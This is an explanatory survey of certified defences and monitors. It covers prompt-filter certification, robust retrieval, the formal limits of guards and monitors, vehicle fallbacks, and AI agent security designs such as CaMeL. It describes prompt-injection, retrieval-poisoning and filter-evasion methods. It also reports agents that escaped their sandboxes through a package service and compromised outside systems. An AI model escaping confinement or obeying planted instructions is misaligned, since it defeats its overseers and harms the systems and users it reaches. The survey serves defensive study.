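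*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) avoids such premises with a procedure called *erase-and-check*, which protects a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. Attackers can often fool such filters by adding apparent gibberish to a harmful request. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt.

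Suppose the filter flags the poison request P. If an attacker appends at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is P itself, so the system blocks the prompt regardless of how the filter reacts to the added tokens.

With erase-and-check, the system is therefore certain to catch at least as large a share of harmful prompts under attack as the filter catches without one. Without an attack, Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts when used as the filter, and a small classifier trained for the purpose caught all 120 test prompts. Without erase-and-check, adding 12 tokens was enough to reduce the classifier's detection rate to zero. A perfect score on 120 prompts supports only the claim that the classifier misses fewer than about 2.5% of harmful prompts from the same source.

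The attacker may add tokens but not change or remove any, so a reworded or translated request is outside the guarantee. Even protection against added tokens becomes expensive when they can go anywhere. For a 100-token prompt, the system has to check:

- 20 shortened versions, if the attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end
- 1,810 versions, if the attacker inserts one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere
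- about 1.3 billion versions, if the attacker scatters up to six tokens throughout the prompt.

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the small classifier took 0.3 seconds per prompt to erase single blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to erase up to six scattered tokens.

Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If someone asks "How do I make poison ivy go away?", erasing the end leaves "How do I make poison", which a good filter should flag. Kumar and colleagues trained their classifier to treat shortened safe prompts as safe, and it passed about 98% of safe prompts. But if the classifier learns to pass "How do I make poison", it will also pass that request when someone really makes it, and the certificate will no longer cover the request.

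### Answering from one document at a time

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Anyone who can get a web page into the search results can try to plant a false answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how often attacks using corrupted passages succeeded against an undefended system based on Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 0.4% with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

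*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the voting idea to documents. Its system, RobustRAG, has the model answer separately from each passage and then combines the answers. Suppose it retrieves ten passages for a multiple-choice question, and an attacker has planted one of them, pushing out the lowest-ranked genuine passage. If the nine genuine passages yield five votes for A, three for B and one for C, the planted passage can at most raise B to four, so A still wins. This holds whatever the planted passage contains, even if the attacker knows the whole system.

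Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords, at most once per answer. It keeps those that reach a threshold and asks the model to write the final answer from them, without the passages. With a threshold of two, a false keyword that only the planted passage supports is never kept. The attacker can still raise the count of a genuine keyword from one to two. To certify a question, a program runs the model with every combination of these borderline keywords and takes the worst answer. If there are more than 15 of them, giving more than 32,768 combinations, the program stops and records no guarantee.

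With one planted passage among ten, RobustRAG guaranteed correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of questions with short free-form answers. It offered no guarantee once half of the passages were malicious. The version that reached 38% answered 71% correctly without an attack and 72% under an actual attack with planted instructions, so that attack was evidently weaker than the worst case. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the undefended system.

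These percentages describe test questions, because computing a certificate requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, and nobody has either for a live question. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which presents a later defence of this kind, overstates the result when it describes RobustRAG as "formally proving that accurate responses are always returned" if the number of malicious documents is limited. The proof succeeded for only some of the questions in each test.

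The guarantee also depends on showing that an attacker can't fill most of the search engine's top results. Xiang and colleagues think it is reasonable to trust a web search engine to prevent this. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) moves the defence to the search itself, where it can keep planted passages out of the results. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines numerical representations of several small groups of retrieved texts, but its standard test is also mild, with one poisoned text among eight.

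### Stable but wrong

These voting methods protect an answer from change, whether or not it is right. A classifier that labels every picture "swan" would have an unlimited radius under randomized smoothing. In tests, researchers count a certificate only when the label is correct, but a user who receives a label and a radius can't use them to check whether the label is correct.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed how an attacker can exploit this. Most attacks search for the smallest change that moves a picture into a wrong class, which leaves it near the boundary, where noisy copies get different labels. The paper's *Shadow Attack* makes a much larger change that people still barely notice, for example by smoothly brightening and darkening the picture while keeping its colour balance. It also averages over many noisy copies during the search, so the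 picture ends up deep inside the wrong class. In one case, the classifier labelled the noisy copies of a black swan as a hook, and the wrong label came with a valid certificate.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.47 for genuine images and 0.65 for attacked ones, so a user who trusted larger radii would have preferred the wrong labels. The attack was less effective on ImageNet, where the radii at the same noise level averaged 0.61 for genuine images and 0.38 for attacked ones.

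Each certificate remains true, because g gives the same wrong label to every picture within the stated distance, and the genuine picture is farther away. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) adds that certificates can help an attacker. The radius is how far a picture must be moved before its label can change, so an attacker who knows it can skip smaller changes, which are certain to fail. An attack that used this information found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks.

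The other methods have the same limitation. Thirty-six of 51 classifiers can agree on a wrong label, and nine genuine web pages can contain the same mistake. The limitation affects erase-and-check less, because it preserves only the answer "harmful", which is right whenever the original request was harmful.

### Removing a person's data from a head

Some certificates for heads depend on what data the backbone learned from, rather than on where it sends its inputs. Suppose someone asks a company to delete their photograph from a classifier's training data. Retraining from scratch without the photograph would remove its influence, but can take hours or longer. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) developed a faster method for linear heads. They call a removal *certified* if, for every set of possible models, the probability that the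 resulting model is in that set is within a factor of e^ε of what it would be after training without the photograph. The factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 1.1 when ε = 0.1.

Training a linear head means finding the weights w* with the lowest loss. Without the photograph, the lowest point is somewhere slightly different. The method estimates where by treating the loss as a quadratic curve and moves the weights there in one *Newton step*:

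w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ measures the photograph's pull on the weights, and H describes how sharply the loss on the remaining data curves around w*. The estimate is slightly off, and the error could reveal something about the photograph. Guo and colleagues hide this error by adding a random term to the loss during training. The errors accumulate over successive removals, and once they exceed a preset budget, the company has to retrain.

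One step may not be accurate enough for heads with many inputs. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) covers the case where the number of weights p grows with the number of examples. In that case, the error shrinks in proportion to p^(−0.5) after one step and p^(−1.5) after two.

The proof covers the whole classifier only if the backbone was not trained on the photograph being removed. If it was, the photograph also influenced the activations for every other picture, and adjusting the head doesn't undo that. Guo and colleagues therefore use a backbone trained on public data. In one test on scene classification, accepting a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed the head to support more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. But public data can include the photograph being removed. This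 backbone was trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and anyone whose photograph was both among them and in the head's training data would still influence the classifier after the removal.

The alternative is to train the backbone with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained model. It uses the same factor e^ε to compare training with and without the example. Guo and colleagues prove that the ε values of the two guarantees add, so a backbone with ε = 1 and a head with ε = 0.1 give the whole classifier ε = 1.1. The head can then be much less noisy than the backbone. In their test on pictures of house numbers, at ε of about 0.1, this method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network with the same guarantee from differential privacy alone.

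### Privacy for a single layer

Differential privacy for a last layer has a similarly limited scope. Suppose a hospital takes a public language model and trains only a new last layer on patients' letters. It uses DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which caps each letter's influence on every training step and adds noise. The guarantee holds however the rest of the model (the backbone) behaves, because the backbone's weights were fixed before the hospital used any letters. It covers only the use of the letters in this training. If a patient had posted one of them online and it was in the backbone's training data, the backbone may have memorised it, and the hospital's privacy bound, ε, doesn't limit what the model reveals from that copy.

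Other parts of the system can break the guarantee even for the data it is supposed to cover. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* using *deduplication*, the removal of repeated or nearly identical examples before training. Engineers usually expect deduplication to improve privacy, since models tend to memorise repeated examples.

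An attacker who wants to know whether a certain picture is in the training set can submit 256 altered versions that the filter counts as duplicates of the picture but not of one another. Similarity works like an angle, so if the threshold is 0.9, each version can have a similarity of 0.9 to the original while any two versions have a similarity of only 0.9² = 0.81. If the original is in the set, the filter removes the versions. If not, all 256 stay in, and the attacker can test whether the trained model has learned them.

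DP-SGD protects against a difference of one example between two training sets, but after deduplication, the sets with and without the original differ in 256 examples. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained models with stated ε values of 1, 1.5 and 3, the attack showed that the true values for the whole system were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. In the mildest case, the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to at least 1,800. The analysis of DP-SGD and the code were both correct, but the proof covered only the data that reached the training algorithm, and the people who needed protection had contributed to the data collected before filtering. A valid guarantee would have to cover deduplication and training together.

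A filter on the model's answers can leak data that the model never learned. Some companies block any output that repeats a passage from the training data. An attacker can write a suspected passage several times in a prompt, leave off the end of the last copy and see whether the model completes it. A capable model nearly always continues such a pattern, so if it doesn't, the filter has probably blocked the answer because the passage is in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the list that such a filter checked, without training the model on them. By guessing one token at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys, with roughly 340,000 queries per key. Differentially private training would not have prevented this, because the keys were in the filter, not the model's weights.

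## What can a verified monitor enforce on an unverified system?

A monitor that blocks every attempt to delete a file works equally well on a spreadsheet and on a language model, whatever data the model learned from. Its guarantee depends on whether every relevant action passes through it in time to be blocked, and on whether people can state what they want to forbid as a rule about actions. Many reasonable prohibitions can't be stated that way.

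### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that can only watch a program's steps and halt it before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor observes a single run and can't foresee the rest of it. It has to halt the program before any step that would break the rule, even if later steps would have corrected the violation, because the program might stop before reaching them.

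Schneider proved that every rule enforceable in this way is a *safety property*, which in verification means specifically a rule that some bad event never happens. Any violation therefore shows up in a finite record of the run, and nothing afterwards can undo it. For example, the monitor for "never send a message after reading a file" needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on halts the program at any attempt to send.

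A monitor can't enforce every rule. If a customer pays for a service, a monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the program provide it. The program may stop, and a monitor can't tell from any finite record that the service will never come. A monitor can't enforce secrecy either, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only what the program actually sends. It can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but that rule also blocks harmless messages.

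Some safety properties are unenforceable too. A missed deadline is a definite violation, but halting the program can't prevent it, because the clock keeps running. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A rule is enforceable only if preventable events are the only ones that can break it. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure by blocking the login. It can't enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because the passage of time can break that rule and the monitor can't stop it.

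Even when a rule is enforceable, the monitor needs the complete mediation that the Air Force panel demanded in 1972. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system. If the monitor's definition of "send" leaves one out, the program can use it without breaking the rule as written.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) studies more powerful monitors, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. Suppose every withdrawal from one bank account must come with a deposit of the same amount into another. The books don't balance until the deposit is made, so a monitor that can only halt the program has to block the withdrawal, which prevents every transfer. An editing monitor can report the withdrawal as complete but hold it back until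 the program attempts the deposit, then carry out both. If the program crashes before then, no money has moved.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that editing monitors can enforce every reasonable *infinite renewal property*. An endless run obeys such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. A property is "reasonable" if a program can check it on any finite run and doing nothing obeys it. Infinite renewal properties include all safety properties and some others, such as the rule that a run must be a series of completed transfers.

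A monitor that can hold back a program's actions can't enforce the rule that the program must eventually close every file it opens. The program could open a second file before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on forever. It would eventually close every file, but at least one file would always be open after the first step, so a monitor that waits for all files to be closed would hold everything back indefinitely.

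Holding an action back also works only if nobody outside needs to see it yet. A monitor can't hold back an email until it has checked what the program does with the reply, because the reply won't come until the email is sent. The software around an AI agent has the same problem with any web request whose answer the agent needs before it can continue.

### Guards and the limits of computation

A guard on a chatbot usually has to judge a finished text by what it means or would cause. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) worked out when a guard can do this without mistakes. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and call a guard *exact* if it blocks all of them and passes everything else. A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can take any text and determine in finitely many steps whether the policy forbids it.

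Their first theorem is that a model that can produce every finite text has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is decidable, the guard can run the algorithm that decides it. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide whether the policy forbids a text w. They run the model with one combination of prompt and random seed after another until it produces w, which must happen eventually. Then they give w and that prompt to the guard, whose verdict is always right.

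If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of corrections would make it exact, which the theorem rules out. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

A monitor can always determine whether an output contains a banned phrase, but it cannot always determine whether a program would delete a file when run. If a program performs some computation and then deletes a file, predicting the deletion requires knowing whether the computation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this in every case.

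The second theorem shows that an exact monitor, which prevents every bad sequence of actions and interrupts nothing else, exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a given sequence is bad. This is easy to decide for file deletion, because the monitor only has to check whether the next action is a deletion, without predicting whether the program will get that far. I think the most useful consequence of the two theorems for system designers is that a ban can be trivial to enforce on a program's actions even when it is impossible to enforce exactly on the program's text.

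The advantage disappears when the harm lies in the content of a message. If the bad event is delivering a text that breaks an undecidable policy, the monitor has to classify the text before releasing it, so it has the same limit as a guard.

The theorems still allow many useful guards. Real language models stop at a maximum length, so they have finitely many possible outputs, and every policy on a finite set is decidable. An exact guard for such a model therefore exists, although perhaps nobody knows how to build it. A guard that blocks everything never lets a forbidden text through, and less extreme guards, which block all forbidden texts and some permitted ones, may be quite usable.

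The theorems also set no lower limit on the average error. Suppose a finite list of texts accounts for 99.9% of what a model produces. A guard that passes the permitted texts on the list and blocks everything else makes no dangerous mistakes, and it blocks a permitted text at most 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, but if the policy is undecidable, no general procedure can construct the guard from the list. Amer and colleagues note that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters need not exist even where exact ones do.

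A guard's low average error rate offers little protection against someone searching for its mistakes. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden text past the guard half the time, then one use in 2,000 does harm, even if the guard makes no errors on the other uses.

### A fallback that always works

If a monitor halts the program that is driving a car towards a wall, the car keeps moving. In the terms of Basin and colleagues, the monitor can observe a collision but can't prevent it, at least by the time it happens. A monitor for a vehicle has to act earlier, and it needs something else to control the vehicle in the program's place.

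The Simplex architecture, introduced in the first section, supplies both. Its verified monitor can switch from the unverified controller to a simple, verified fallback. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains how the classic design works.

The proof relies on a *recoverable region* R, the largest set of states in which the fallback can take over and keep the vehicle safe from then on. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows s when the vehicle carries out command a, and β(s) for the fallback's command. Then R contains no unsafe states, and whenever s is in R, so is f(s, β(s)). At each check:

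1. The monitor measures the current state s.
2. The unverified controller proposes a command a.
3. The monitor calculates f(s, a), or every state that could result if the outcome is uncertain.
4. If all of these lie in R, the vehicle carries out a.
5. Otherwise the monitor switches to the fallback, and the vehicle carries out β(s).

As in the earlier example of the car and the parked lorry, a vehicle that starts in the safe set R never leaves it. Here, this is because the monitor approves a command only after checking that it keeps the vehicle in R, and the fallback's commands do so by definition. The vehicle therefore has a safe way out at every step, whatever the unverified controller proposes.

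R is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and the fallback is to brake as hard as possible, at b = 8 metres per second squared. The monitor checks every T = 0.1 seconds. Between checks, the unverified controller may accelerate at up to A = 3 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car speeds up for the whole interval and then brakes, so the free distance it needs is

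d = vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

The car covers 2.0 metres during the interval, reaches 20.3 metres per second and takes another 25.8 metres to stop, for a total of 27.8 metres. If the monitor switches to braking whenever less than this distance is free, the car always stops in time. If the monitor checked only once per second, the car would need 54.6 metres.

In the classic design, the fallback then stays in control permanently, which would leave the car stopped in front of the obstacle. Phan and colleagues return control to the network once the vehicle is far enough from the switching boundary, or once a simulation shows that the network won't trigger another switch soon. The choice affects how smoothly the vehicle drives but not its safety, because the monitor still checks every command.

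### Fallbacks that nobody has proved

Full braking is an easy fallback to analyse, but a good fallback for a group of aircraft may be a neural network or a complicated optimization program that engineers may be unable to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for advance verification by checking each of the fallback's plans just before the vehicle might need it.

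At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with that one and ends in a condition that is safe to maintain indefinitely. A car might accelerate for one interval and then brake to a stop, and aircraft might end up flying in circles that never cross. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and the vehicle carries out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the vehicle carries out the next command from the sequence stored earlier.

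The invariant is now that the stored sequence is safe from the current state onwards. It holds at the start because engineers must supply a safe sequence before the vehicle moves. After that, the monitor replaces it only with another safe sequence. Mehmood and colleagues prove from this that the vehicle stays safe even if both controllers are wrong.

A monitor that rejected every new sequence would satisfy the theorem but prevent the vehicle from getting anywhere. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency. It guarantees that the main controller's commands always go through, provided that each command leaves a safe way out, that the fallback controller always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and that the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

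In one test, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle to the opposite side. With the networks alone, two of the aircraft collided. With the monitor, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. They flew in a pattern that resembled a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The proof still requires a monitor that evaluates sequences correctly, and the monitor needs an accurate model of how the vehicle moves. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this too great a burden, because conventional control theory needs such a model too. The comparison is fair, but safety depends more on the model here, because it is the only evidence that the fallback's plans will work.

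### Learned safety boundaries

When engineers can't calculate R, they sometimes train a second neural network to describe it. This network computes a *barrier function* B, which assigns a number to each state. B must be zero or more at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. The closer B is to zero, the more slowly it may fall as the vehicle moves, and at zero it may not fall at all. A vehicle that starts with B at zero or above can therefore never reach an unsafe state.

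For the braking car, B could be the free distance minus the stopping distance, v²/16. Full braking shrinks both distances at the same rate, so B stays constant. Any weaker braking reduces B, so the monitor allows only full braking when B = 0.

A learned B may be wrong, and checking it everywhere is slow. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) tried this check for a satellite approaching another satellite. A standard verifier took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and about four minutes for one with four such layers. It had produced no result after two hours for eight layers of 16 neurons.

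They propose checking B during the flight, and only where the satellite could soon go. At each step, their monitor uses the thruster limits to calculate a region that contains every position and speed the satellite could reach within a set time. It then verifies B in the part of that region near B's zero boundary. Because a check takes up to one interval, and the next result arrives an interval later, the monitor looks two intervals further ahead than the fallback needs. If the fallback needs 3 seconds and the interval is 0.1 seconds, it looks 3.2 seconds ahead.

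The monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, within the 100-millisecond interval. Henzinger and colleagues ran 323 flights from random starting points with a 16-layer network that had failed ordinary verification. The monitor raised a warning on 5 flights when it looked 4 seconds ahead and on 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead reveals more faults in B, but some may lie in places the satellite would never have visited.

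The average time is encouraging, but the theorem requires every check to finish within the interval. Checks take longest near the boundary of the safe region, where the monitor has the most to verify and a delay matters most. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a fallback may start too late when the satellite is already close to the boundary.

### Shields during training

In *reinforcement learning*, a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and some of its errors could wreck a real machine. During training, engineers can put a monitor called a *shield* between the controller and the machine to replace dangerous actions with safe ones.

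Phan and colleagues tested what a network learns behind a monitor when trained to balance a hinged pole. In one version, a filter replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a large penalty for proposing an unrecoverable action, and the fallback then ended the attempt safely. They trained networks for a million steps with each of two learning algorithms and tested them from the same 1,000 starting positions.

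The networks that had learned from replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every test, while those that had learned from penalties never did. A plausible explanation is that the filter had always corrected the first group's bad actions, so those networks never encountered the consequences.

Both groups were safe while the fallback was available, so a shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the network learns. But the guarantee applies to the network and the shield together, so an engineer who removes the shield after training has only the test results to rely on. For the better networks, 1,000 tests produced no unrecoverable action, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of similar starting positions lead to one.

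### Ground avoidance in fighter aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function by surrounding it with a monitor and recovery functions that engineers can assure by conventional means. One practical advantage, according to Hobbs and colleagues, is that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the monitor again. They add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system, not justify using a main controller that nobody trusts at all.

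In the best-known example, the unverified controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. Such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the terrain. The Air Force Reserve Command says the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it has cleared the ground.

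Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 went into a dive. It fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

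Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. An older count from the Air Force Research Laboratory was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. Both organisations helped to develop the system, so neither is disinterested, but in a case like the one in Arizona there is little doubt about what prevented the crash. The F-35 has carried Auto GCAS since 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

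The flight tests are more informative about the system's reliability than a count of saves, which leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Air Combat Command reports that the tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. This suggests that fewer than about 0.2% of recoveries fail in conditions like those of the tests. For commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues cite a much stricter threshold of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that by testing alone.

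Auto GCAS also relies on GPS and a digital terrain map. If the position or the map is wrong, the system may work as designed and still fail to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

### A proved monitor on a wet road

The monitor for the braking car keeps 27.8 metres free because, in its model, the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second squared. Suppose rain reduces this to 4. The car now needs 51.5 metres to stop from 20.3 metres per second, or 53.5 metres including the interval before the next check. The monitor still allows the unverified controller to accelerate with 27.8 metres free. At the next check it switches to the brakes, as its proof requires, and the car hits the obstacle at 14.4 metres per second, about 52 kilometres per hour.

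The proof is still valid, but the model is wrong because the engineers calculated R for a dry road. A valid proof also rested on a wrong model in the HACMS trials, where Draper Laboratory drove a ground vehicle into obstacles.

One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model. If the engineers assume that braking can be anywhere between 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the monitor keeps 53.5 metres free. The car is then safe on both roads, but on the dry one it keeps almost twice the distance it needs. On ice that allows braking of only 1 metre per second squared, the car would need 208 metres, and the guarantee would fail again. Somebody still has to decide how bad a road to plan for, because that can't be determined by proving things about the monitor.

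Another remedy is to test the model while the car is driving. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives these tests from the model used in the safety proof. At each step, the monitor compares sensor measurements with what the model allows. As long as every step fits, the proof applies to the real vehicle's motion so far. If a step doesn't fit, the proof no longer guarantees safety, and the monitor triggers a fail-safe action.

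For the car on the wet road, this warning may come too late. After the first 0.1 seconds of full braking, the model predicts a speed of 19.5 metres per second, but the speedometer shows 19.9. The monitor detects that the model is wrong, but by then the car needs 49.5 metres to stop and has only 23.7 left.

An earlier hard stop on the same road would have revealed the problem while there was still room to keep a longer distance. Gentle braking would not have revealed it, because a car slowing at 2 metres per second squared behaves the same on either road.

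## What can be guaranteed about an AI agent by certifying only the software around it?

An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by calling programs known as *tools*. It mostly acts inside computers, so a monitor can intercept a call to send an email or delete a file without predicting how anything will move, whereas a monitor for a car needs a model of the road. Deciding whether to allow the call is harder, because that depends on what the user wanted. The monitor can only enforce a written policy, which may not match what people meant.

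The main threat is *prompt injection*. Agents read emails, web pages and files, and anyone who can write to one of these can plant instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the user. Simon Willison, the programmer who named the problem, says it arises because the model receives the user's request and the untrusted text as a single stream of tokens. He knows of no reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of the stream and ignore them in another.

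### The model as an untrusted program

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security groups, proposes that engineers stop relying on the model for security and treat it as an operating system treats an ordinary program, which may attempt anything. A monitor would enforce the policy wherever the agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or changes stored data. The security argument should then hold for any model, even one that has been manipulated by an attacker, makes mistakes or has goals of its own. The aim is to block forbidden actions in time, not to make the model honest or accurate.

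For such an agent, the trusted computing base includes:

- the host operating system and the sandboxes that confine the agent
- the reference monitor, which may consist of several gateways as long as they jointly check every relevant action
- the policy
- any labels that record where data came from, and the code that updates them
- any part of a tool that enforcement relies on.

This list excludes the model, most tools and everything they return. The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted part, so the monitor has to withstand hostile requests as a kernel does. Few agents run on anything like seL4, so in practice most of this trusted code has not been formally verified.

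The paper analyses eleven real attacks on commercial agents and lists which security principles each one violated. Most violated two.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow: secrets don't reach places that shouldn't have them | 11 |
| Least privilege: a component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation: no request bypasses the check | 3 |
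| Tamper resistance: attackers can't alter the trusted part | 2 |
| Human weak link: the design allows for people's mistakes | 2 |

The researchers chose these cases as examples, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. But the cases suggest that controlling access is not enough. An agent may have good reason to read a password file and to use the network, and still do harm by combining the two.

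Some critics think that a sufficiently capable model will escape any enclosure, and one incident gives them some support. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the model's own safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes found that they could communicate through a shared service for downloading software packages. They also used this service to reach the internet. With no outside attacker directing them, they then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

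*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to poor implementation. The sandboxes blocked direct connections, but the package service would make requests on an agent's behalf. The Air Force panel had described the same weakness in operating-system services in 1972. The diagnosis seems right, because the guarantee required complete mediation and mediation was incomplete. But the incident also shows that complete mediation is hard to achieve when agents depend on large general-purpose services, as the paper acknowledges.

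### One task in CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with a task like this one. A user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in the company's "general" chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

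The *privileged* model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", messages, EmailAddress)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter then runs the program line by line:

1. It calls the tool that reads the channel and stores the text as `messages`, together with a record of where the text came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the text.
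2. It gives the text to the *quarantined* model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores this as `address`, and it inherits the record attached to `messages`.
3. Before sending, it passes the name of the tool, the arguments and their records to a policy. The policy is an ordinary Python function that answers "allow" or "deny".

Suppose an attacker has posted a message in the channel telling AI assistants to forward the company's files. The message may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can't call any tools, and the program has no line that forwards files. The attacker can influence only the value of `address`. The agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on trusted input, a property security researchers call *control-flow integrity*. If the program contains an `if` statement, untrusted text may still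 determine which branch the agent takes, but it can't add a branch.

If the attacker posts a false address for Bob, the plan doesn't change, but the message goes to the attacker unless the policy stops it. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues would block this attack by forbidding direct messages to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. It would also block the message when nobody is attacking, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel and the policy checks only the source of an address, not whether it is correct. The company could have the agent look up addresses in a staff directory, or relax the rule and accept the risk.

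CaMeL also does not guarantee the content of a text. If the user asks for a summary of project emails to be sent to a manager, one of the emails could cause the quarantined model to write that a late project is on schedule. The correct tool would then send the manager a false summary.

Even the guarantee about actions holds only if the interpreter follows the program and keeps the records correctly, and the tool descriptions are accurate. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers named its lack of formality as a limitation. CaMeL's guarantee is therefore an argument about a design, without the machine-checked link to the running code that seL4 has.

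### How well CaMeL works, and what it costs

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, with attacks hidden in the data the tools return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks.

Newer tests confirm CaMeL's security but show a greater drawback. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. They gave CaMeL no policies, so only the fixed plans protected the agents.

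| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

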